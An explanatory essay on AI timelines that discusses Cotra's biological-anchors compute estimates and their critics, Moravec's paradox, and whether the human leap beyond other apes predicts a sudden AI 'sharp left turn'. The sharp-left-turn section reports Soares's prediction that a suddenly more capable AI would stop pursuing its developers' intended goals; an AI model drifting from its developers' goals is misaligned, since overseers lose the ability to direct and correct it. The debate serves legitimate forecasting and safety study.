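The other three anchors use the same kind of calculation, but with as many parameters as a neural network of that speed would normally have, about 3 × 10¹⁴. They differ from one another only in the length of a trial, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience needed during training to determine whether one version of the model is better than another. A language model's prediction of the next word can be scored at once, but judging how well a model learns new trades may take months.

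| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, trials of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, trials of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, trials of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra raised the median of the lifetime estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP by ruling out anything below the 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar and assigning less probability to values up to 10²⁷. She did this because companies could easily have afforded training runs of that size, and a transformative system would have been worth far more than it cost.

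The weights are her own judgements. She combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, she put the chance at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Why evolution might set an upper limit

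Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight, but was 90 per cent confident that that much compute or less would be enough. If blind selection found human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers using the same amount should be able to find it too, and they have some advantages. Food and space determined the size of animal populations, so evolution probably used far more animals than the search required. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, because clever animals often died by accident, whereas engineers can directly test the ability they want.

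Cotra also pointed out that machines were already doing better than the comparison with evolution would suggest. AlphaStar's training run was equivalent to about a hundredth of a second of evolution, which should have made it about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, yet it played StarCraft at a professional level. Comparing it with jellyfish is a little unfair, but the result suggests that for some abilities engineers need far less computation than evolution did.

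No one knows how much less. Shulman and Bostrom list other waste that engineers could avoid, such as mutations that have always killed their carriers, or the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. They thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce the estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The K computer could have performed 10¹⁶ FLOP in one second. The evolutionary estimate is therefore almost no guide to the minimum computation that AI could need.

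### What the estimate leaves out

Including some omitted factors would raise the estimate. Animals evolved in the real world, but a simulation of evolution also has to compute their environment. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) accepts the count of brain computation but argues that it leaves out the environment. Cotra expected environments to take much less computation to run than the models being trained in them, and she based her 90 per cent figure on the assumption that suitable data and environments would be available.

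How much computation the environment adds depends on which animals need a detailed world. If each of the 10²¹ worms gets surroundings that take 10¹¹ FLOPS to simulate, about what a modest graphics card can do, the total rises ten-million-fold, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. But if the worms need almost no surroundings, and only ten billion larger animals get a detailed world at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS each, simulating the environment takes less computation than simulating the worms' brains. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably be a better way to evolve intelligence than a close copy of nature. Language models avoid much of the need to simulate an environment, because they learn from text written by people who had lived in the real world.

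The estimate also counts only one planet, and because of the observation selection effect, we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however rare such planets are. If one Earth-like planet in a million produces intelligence, a search that copied evolution would need, on average, a million Earths' worth of computation, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Engineers could avoid this extra computation only if they could skip the steps that needed luck.

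Cotra knew that her estimate left out the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA, among other things. She also thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways. She left the median at 10⁴¹ partly to allow roughly for the omissions, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as imaginary dialogues. The first is with Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010.

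Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that a figure for one doesn't determine the figure for the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation that AI requires depends on how well its builders understand what they are doing, and we can't learn from facts about worms when they will understand it. He agreed that AI would come eventually, since brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thought people can almost never predict when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

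Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He said she had asked when it would become affordable to build AI by making the systems of 2020 bigger, without predicting that AI would be built that way. If somebody found a better route, AI would arrive earlier. Karnofsky defended this reading at more length in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

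Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. In his dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy concedes that the estimate is not a good upper limit if ignorance means that AI will need much more computation than biology suggests. Yudkowsky's character replies that the new proposal already requires about ten trillion times as much computation as earlier estimates, which were based on a single brain.

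Karnofsky's reply is weak here because only the evolution anchor comes with a reason to think that its amount of computation would be enough. The anchors in the middle of the table extrapolate from the neural networks of 2020 and could be too low as easily as too high, yet they get most of the weight and largely determine the date of 2052. The evolution anchor helps answer the claim that no conceivable amount of computation could produce human-level AI, but we can't use it to judge whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2090.

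### How actual training runs compare

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In July 2026, Epoch still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many such figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) speculative, and it inferred the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from hints about its training cost. There seem to be no published estimates for the closed models released in 2026, whose training runs may well have been larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but not how much computing went into any one model.

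Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the computation a human brain performs in 32 years. It fell short of the lifetime anchor's median by a factor of 20, of the lowest neural network anchor by a factor of 20,000, and of the evolution anchor by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴. At the rate of computation Cotra estimates for nematodes, evolution would perform as much computation as the run in 50 seconds.

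These comparisons understate the progress because Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, as recent estimates suggest, one operation after five years achieves as much as about 240 did in 2020. Grok 4's training run would then be equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is more than the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of the lowest neural network anchor.

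If a training run passes an anchor and the economy carries on much as before, that is evidence that the anchor was too low. The unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was far too low by this test, as Cotra had expected. The evolution anchor is much harder to test. If transformative AI arrives after a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, that will be equally consistent with an upper limit of 10³⁵, 10⁴¹ or 10⁵⁰. The only strong evidence against the anchor would be a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP that failed to produce transformative AI, and even if training compute grew fivefold a year, nobody would reach that size for about twenty years. Much of the recent growth came from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying for that long.

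The two figures also measure slightly different things. Evolution's total includes every failed design, while a training run's FLOP count excludes the many failed experiments researchers ran before finding the design it uses.

### What forecasters have revised

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her median was roughly 2040, about a decade earlier than in her original forecast. She now used a less demanding definition of transformative AI and thought it more likely that training with short trials would be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

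The biggest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, not in the biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that both Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a revised model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model found that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. The forecasters were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the actual rate was nearer 200 per cent.

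Astral Codex Ten traces the mistake mainly to one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower still, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Matching an old system turned out to be a poor guide because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have plenty to discover.

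Small differences in growth rate matter a great deal over many orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took a little over 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was about twelve orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

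The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor with trials lasting hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.) He also thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, although Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's original median.

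Alexander also argues that we can rule out trials lasting seconds, because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a trial in training, not of the tasks the finished system can do. Language models learn mostly by predicting one word at a time, and their success at much longer tasks is some evidence that skills learned in short trials carry over to longer tasks.

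Some forecasters now rely on task length instead of biology. The AI Futures Project originally estimated the computation required for an "automated coder" from measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. This approach starts from the performance of real AI systems, but forecasters still have to guess how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete, and whether the trend in task length will continue that far.

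## The order in which evolution and AI acquired their abilities

Counting neurons gives a rough estimate of how much computation evolution used, but it doesn't show which abilities were hard to evolve. Several researchers have tried to infer this from the order in which animals acquired their abilities and how long each one took.

### The biological sequence

| Ability | Approximate first appearance |
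|---|---|
| Nervous systems | 600 million years ago |
| Brains that steer an animal towards food and away from danger | Before 540 million years ago |
| Learning from reward by trial and error | 500 million years ago, in early vertebrates |
| Planning by imagining actions beforehand | 220 million years ago, in early mammals |
| Primate brains | 65 million years ago |
| Language | 135,000 to 500,000 years ago |
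| Writing and written arithmetic | 5,000 years ago |
| Mathematical proof | 2,500 years ago |

Fossils date the first brains to before 540 million years ago, according to *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains*. It is harder to establish what those brains could do, because behaviour leaves few fossils. The dates given for learning and planning are therefore the dates of the animal groups in which those abilities probably began.

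This section follows *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) in assigning abilities to groups of animals. Bennett proposes that our ancestors acquired five main capabilities, each built on earlier ones. The first animals with brains could steer by sorting what they sensed into good and bad and turning towards the good. Bacteria do something similar, but without neurons or muscles. Early vertebrates could also learn which actions tended to bring a reward in a given situation. The first mammals could imagine several actions and choose the one with the best outcome. Primates added an understanding of other minds, and humans added speech. Bennett calls this a simplified model and warns that an ability that appeared in early mammals may also have evolved in other animals.

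Language is especially hard to date. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) argues that because every living human population has full language, the capacity for it must be older than the first split between those populations. The paper combines 15 genetic studies to put that split at about 135,000 years ago, although the individual estimates range from 53,000 to 210,000. The capacity probably existed by then, but it could be older. *On the antiquity of language* (Dediu and Levinson, 2013) argues that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make language about half a million years old. Even at that age, language would have existed for less than a thousandth of the time since the first brains.

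### Brooks's timetable

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Brooks (1990) based a forecast on a similar timetable. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while expert knowledge goes back only a few hundred years. He concluded that language, reasoning and expertise are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. This took evolution most of its time, so he thought it was the hard part. He made the same argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991).

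He built his robots in the same order. The bottom layer of control in his first robot, Allen, kept it from hitting things by treating every sonar echo as a push away from the object. A second layer made it set off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third detected distant places and steered the robot towards them. The bottom layer kept working as he added the others.

The timetable is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. For most of the three billion years before vertebrates, there were no nerves or muscles for selection to improve, and animals may not have been able to evolve until there was enough oxygen. Two of Brooks's other robots, Tom and Jerry, also weaken his argument. They were toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving objects, and their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. This suggests that a crude version of an ancient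 ability can be very easy to build, although matching an animal's performance is much harder.

### Moravec's paradox

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled researchers' shock in the early 1970s when they connected their reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms. The programs reasoned about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

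His explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection had organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. We don't notice how good we are at seeing and moving, because everybody can do both. We are much worse at arithmetic. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits and got everything after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

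Moravec's paradox is based on comparing machines with people, and natural selection made people very good at perception and movement but poor at arithmetic. Machines therefore have a much higher standard to meet in movement than in arithmetic. This doesn't show that movement is harder than reasoning in an absolute sense, although Moravec thought it was.

Moravec (2003) later used the idea to predict a schedule for robots in *Robots, After All*. He estimated that evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to animals with brains as capable as a guppy's. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. He reasoned that if evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty, robots should match the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry in about 35 years. He expected them to resemble lizards first, then mice, monkeys and people, and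 to acquire abstract reasoning last.

Moravec soon pushed back the early part of his schedule. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he thought lizard-like robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010, but three years later he said 2020. His account of brain evolution also gives a reason to doubt that the time an ability took to evolve shows how difficult it is. The largest brains changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out, so part of that time reflects the presence of dinosaurs.

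### Must machines move before they can reason?

People in this debate have confused two predictions. One is that reasoning will be easier for machines than movement, and the other is that machines can't reason well until they can perceive and move. Brooks held both, so he expected reasoning to come late but without much trouble. If only the first is true, reasoning should come before movement.

The main biological evidence that movement has to come first is that intelligent animals move. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec pointed out that no plant or stationary animal has a complex nervous system, while octopuses, whose shellfish relatives barely move, have good eyes and large brains. Moving animals keep meeting new situations, which favours general methods over specialised ones. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he inferred that mobile robots were the most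 likely route to solving problems such as common sense.

A clam has no brain because a brain would be of little use to it, and selection builds only what helps an organism more than it burdens it. Engineers have no such restriction. An early comment on Moravec's work, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, made this point by objecting that evolution could not reach every possible design. The comment was disputing an argument for neural networks, which later became the basis of most AI, but its logic is still right.

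The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the best-known recent version of the argument from animals. In 2023 he said that society would probably get "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI, OODA Loop reports. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes his reason: a cat remembers, understands the physical world, plans complex actions and even reasons better than the largest language models. In May 2025 he said that scaling up language models was "just not going to" produce human-level AI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In April 2026 he still called language models essentially a dead end, Brown University (2026) reports.

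LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action and can therefore be used for planning. Bennett attributes a similar ability to the first mammals. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and intends to train such models on video, audio and sensor data as well as text.

LeCun's ordering is a real forecast only if it means that machines will be unable to do some purely intellectual work, such as mathematics, until they understand the physical world as a cat does. If "human-level" instead includes everything a person can do with their body, then cat-level AI has to come first or at the same time, because people can do most of what cats can.

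### Results in mathematics, programming and housework

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Only a small fraction of the contestants, who are among the best school mathematicians in the world, score that high.

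AI also improved quickly at programming. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can resolve 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects by changing the code. The best systems resolved about a third of them in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved about 81 per cent in November 2025. That figure is probably inflated, because models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

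Robots did much worse on housework. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and gave entrants 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winner scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished tasks. Robots did make some progress that year. The company Physical Intelligence showed one that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, but it still made many mistakes.

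The percentages aren't directly comparable, because test designers choose how difficult their tests are. Comparing the machines with people is more useful. Very few people could win a medal at the Olympiad, but almost any adult could do the chores in BEHAVIOR. On that comparison, Moravec was right that machines would match human reasoning more easily than human movement.

The same results count heavily against the prediction that machines must perceive and move before they can reason well. The systems that won Olympiad medals had never controlled a body. Some had learned from images, so they had some perception, but they had nothing like the physical competence of a rat. If a machine needed that competence of its own to reason well, these systems should have failed.

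### Why reasoning came first

Brooks rejected the idea that the speed-up of evolution in his timetable came from the emergence of symbols, and that AI researchers could therefore skip the early stages and start with symbols. He did so because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, and because he thought symbols would fit a robot's sensors badly unless engineers had first built its physical abilities.

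Language models took something like this shortcut, but the people who wrote their training text had already learned about the world by perceiving it and moving through it. Someone who writes that a glass fell off the table and broke passes on a fact about glass and gravity. So the claim that reasoning rests on perception and movement may be true of the civilisation that produced the text, even though it is false of each model trained on it.

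Text also records reasoning much better than it records movement. A published proof sets out most of its steps, but nobody writes down how hard each finger presses on a wet plate, and few people could. Robots need recordings of movement, which are scarce. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, nearly 3,000 times less. An hour of handling objects contains more raw data than an hour of reading, so the real gap is hard to measure. Developers can also check a proof or a program automatically, while a person has to clean up when a robot drops a plate.

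*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives data an important role but keeps part of the evolutionary explanation. Erdil points out that age alone can't explain the pattern, because communication is an old ability, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the evolutionary explanation applies only to abilities that are old and have been under strong selection for most of that time. Vision and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because being good at it brings little advantage when other members of the species are bad at it.

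Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. We judge a task to be hard if the best people are far better at it than the average person. Selection has made nearly everyone good at the abilities it worked on longest, so these look easy. Erdil suggests treating a large gap between average and excellent performers with the same amount of training as one sign that AI will automate a task early. He expected AI to automate mathematical research, software engineering and writing before car repair, plumbing and surgery. The results so far fit this forecast, but it wasn't a severe test of his idea, because by December 2024 language models were already writing code and robots were still clumsy.

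Abilities that are old but have plenty of data provide a better test of whether evolutionary age or the supply of data predicts what machines learn first. Recognising faces is ancient and important to survival, yet by 2018 the best programs were as accurate as trained forensic examiners, because developers had millions of labelled photographs. Walking is much older than the use of hands. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had hiked up and down a Swiss mountain trail in about the time recommended for people. It had learned to walk in simulation, where practice is plentiful. Simulating cloth, food and fingertips is much harder, and robots are still poor at handling cloth and food. The supply of practice correctly predicts that machines would learn to walk before they could handle objects well, while the idea that older abilities are harder for machines predicts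 the opposite order.

### Whether skipping stages makes AI brittle

A defender of Brooks or LeCun can reply that current systems only seem to reason well, and that they fail in strange ways because they lack the older abilities. Moravec made this complaint about an earlier generation of AI, in which a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

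Some evidence supports the reply. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, added irrelevant remarks to primary-school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The worst-affected model lost about 65 percentage points of accuracy. In 2025 the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner to do office errands, such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people using the same controls completed 95 per cent. The robot accepted simple commands, so poor motor control can't explain the difference. The models often lost track of where things were or what the people around them were doing.

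The office errands are good evidence for the gap LeCun describes, but the arithmetic errors are weaker evidence that skipping stages caused it. In the same Apple study, OpenAI's o1-preview, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, lost only about 17 points. It had no more experience of the physical world than the other models, so at least part of the brittleness came from something other than a lack of such experience.

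Evolution built language on top of movement. Engineers are also working in the reverse order, by adding movement to AI systems that already handle language. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started as a model trained on text and images from the internet, and was then trained to control a robot arm. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a predecessor without the internet training, which suggests that learning from text and images helped it control the arm.

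### What evolutionary age predicts

People are probably very good at anything that has been under strong selection for a long time, so machines will need a lot of skill to match them. This is a reason to expect plumbers to be harder to replace than programmers, unless robot data becomes much cheaper. But the history of selection is a poor guide to the order in which machines will acquire abilities, because machines can learn from text, photographs or simulations that no animal had.

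No robot yet matches a cat, but this is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do scientific research at a desk. It is better evidence about when it will be able to do laboratory work that requires hands. A forecast of how much AI will speed up science therefore has to treat the two kinds of work separately.

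## Why humans pulled far ahead of other apes, and whether AI could do the same

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is recent given that nervous systems have existed for about a hundred times as long. Since then, people have developed the technology to walk on the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. Some AI forecasters expect a similar leap in machines, where a modest change suddenly makes a system far more capable at almost everything. Whether human evolution supports that forecast depends on what caused the human leap.

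### A bigger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving it into a soup and counting the stained cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is about as many as expected for a primate with a brain of our size. In primates, the number of neurons grows nearly in proportion to the weight of the brain. In rodents, neurons get larger as their number increases, so a rodent brain with 86 billion of them would weigh about 35 kilograms.

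The human brain seems to have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. A chimpanzee's brain weighs less than a third as much as ours, and a count from one hemisphere suggests its cortex has about 7.4 billion neurons, a little under half our number. But the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain why humans pulled ahead. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion, more than twice our number.

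A few genetic changes seem to have contributed a lot to this growth. About five million years ago, part of an older gene was duplicated, producing ARHGAP11B, which only humans and their extinct relatives have. In 2020 researchers in Germany and Japan put it into marmoset fetuses, whose cortex then grew larger and more folded. Another group of duplicated genes, NOTCH2NL, keeps the stem cells of the cortex dividing for longer, so that they produce more neurons. These experiments show how easily a primate brain can grow. The researchers ended the marmoset pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows whether the larger brains would have made the animals cleverer.

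### What people learn from one another

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. On problems about space, quantity and cause, both groups got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about half that. The children had hardly begun their education, but they were already much better at learning from other people.

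Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. One person improves a tool, others copy the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there. Researchers call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people learn from each other and improve over generations beyond what any individual could invent.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people depend on this inheritance even to feed themselves. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they hadn't learned the full method of preparing nardoo, and they apparently left out steps needed to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of it, grew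 steadily weaker and died.

The archaeological record also suggests that a larger brain was not enough. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the most complex tools took about seven steps, and after that some took as many as 18. People had brains as large as ours about 300,000 years ago, but most of the growth in human capability came later, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

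### Animals can learn skills they could not invent

Two experiments published in 2024 make it harder to say what is special about human culture. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box of peanuts that opened only if they fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer, put the ball in and shut the drawer. None of them worked out how to do this in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to open the box over the next three months.

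Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. To reach sugar in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees without a demonstrator never managed it, even in colonies that had the box for 24 days. The researchers could train a demonstrator only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Five of the 15 bees that foraged with a trained demonstrator learned to open the box, although none of them got a reward for the first step.

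So an insect can learn a skill it would probably never have invented. In both experiments, however, people invented the skill, and the animals passed it on without adding to it.

Homing pigeons can improve on routes they learn from other birds. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro had pairs of pigeons fly home together, replacing the more experienced bird with a new one after each series of flights. Over five generations, the routes grew steadily more direct. This improvement had a limit, because no route can be shorter than a straight line.

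Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is unique because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. They suggest that it can keep developing because people can imagine and combine an unlimited number of goals and subgoals. For example, a better stone axe leads to better woodwork, which leads to boats. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the human mind acquired that ability.

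### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) introduced the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden jump in what an AI system can do outside the fields it was trained in. He expects that at some point a system will begin to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers. He separately predicts that such a system would stop pursuing the goals its developers intended.

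Soares thinks this could happen because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. In his account, the AI doesn't have to redesign itself first. People can't redesign their brains, yet with machines they can travel far faster and higher, and carry far heavier cargo, than any other animal.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion from genetics. In a written debate with Christiano, he pointed out that brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, some small change to an ape's brain must open up a great many fields at once. An AI developer might come across a similar change.

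He added that a precursor with most of the ingredients may have hardly any of the impact. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but being that close made little practical difference.

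The argument shows that small causes can have big effects, but it overstates the role of genes. Humans with the same brains spent most of their history making stone tools. If a small genetic change made physics possible, it did so only after thousands of generations had passed on what they learned.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had answered the argument from chimpanzees in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology mainly because natural selection never favoured those abilities in them. A simple change might therefore have made their ancestors much better at both. Even among humans, an individual gains little by passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers try to make their systems useful throughout development, so they should find such improvements earlier, and usefulness should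 grow more steadily.

He also pointed out a limit on how much the human leap can tell us. Suppose that if intelligence naturally comes in leaps, the human leap was certain, and that if it doesn't, the leap still had a one-in-three chance because of a change in what selection favoured. Observing the leap then multiplies the odds that intelligence comes in leaps by

1 ÷ ⅓ = 3

so that odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4. The likelier it is that evolution would have produced a leap anyway, the less the leap tells us about intelligence.

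Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from humans, but no reason to expect it to develop smoothly. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats smooth progress as established, but Christiano only needed to show that the human example is weak evidence for a leap.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, split Christiano's argument into two claims. He thought it roughly 50 per cent likely that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and only roughly 30 per cent likely that AI developers would continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement.

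His main doubt about the first claim was that culture may be of little use to an animal that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average length of the chain of learners, including the one who gets it wrong, is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

This is 10 learners at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture abruptly more valuable. On this account, there was no large benefit that selection had failed to exploit, because culture was not worth much until our ancestors could copy well.

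On the second claim, Ngo recalled that most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea for long enough, computing power may grow so much in the meantime that the idea produces a much larger jump when somebody finally tries it. Developers may also have to train for whatever they can measure and hope that other skills follow. In that case, trying to build something useful would smooth out progress less than Christiano supposed.

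### Pope's calculation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offered a specific cause for the human leap. He describes evolution as a slow outer loop that shapes learners, each with a fast inner loop of learning. An animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost and only a slight change in the mix of genes remains.

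He estimated the scale of the waste as follows. If a brain updates what it has learned only twice a second, then over a generation of 20 years it makes

2 × 20 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, about 120,000 updates survive. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. Once people could pass on knowledge, a sudden acceleration was bound to follow, even if individual brains had improved only gradually.

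The figure of 100,000 assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which is hard to check. In MacKay's idealised sexual population, a genome with a hundred million useful positions, half of them right, would at first gain about 6,000 bits a generation. If a brain update adds only one bit, culture's advantage falls to about 20-fold. But Pope counts only one brain, while culture draws on millions, so the figure is only an illustration. Culture is still clearly much faster than genes, since people got from the first farms to the Moon in about 500 generations.

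Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. The most efficient known use of a computing budget is to put most of it into a single large model. Developers don't train millions of tiny models, delete them and keep only a slightly better design. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. Researchers have tried methods with a heavy inner loop, including one that spent 10 to 40 times as much computation there as in the outer loop, but other researchers later got about the same results with almost no inner loop.

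Developers usually train each new model from scratch. But if each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even reusing their training perfectly would save little computation.

Pope sees two ways AI might still take off quickly. AI systems might do much of the research that improves AI, or they might seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the existing one.

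### Whether animals lacked a way to pass on knowledge

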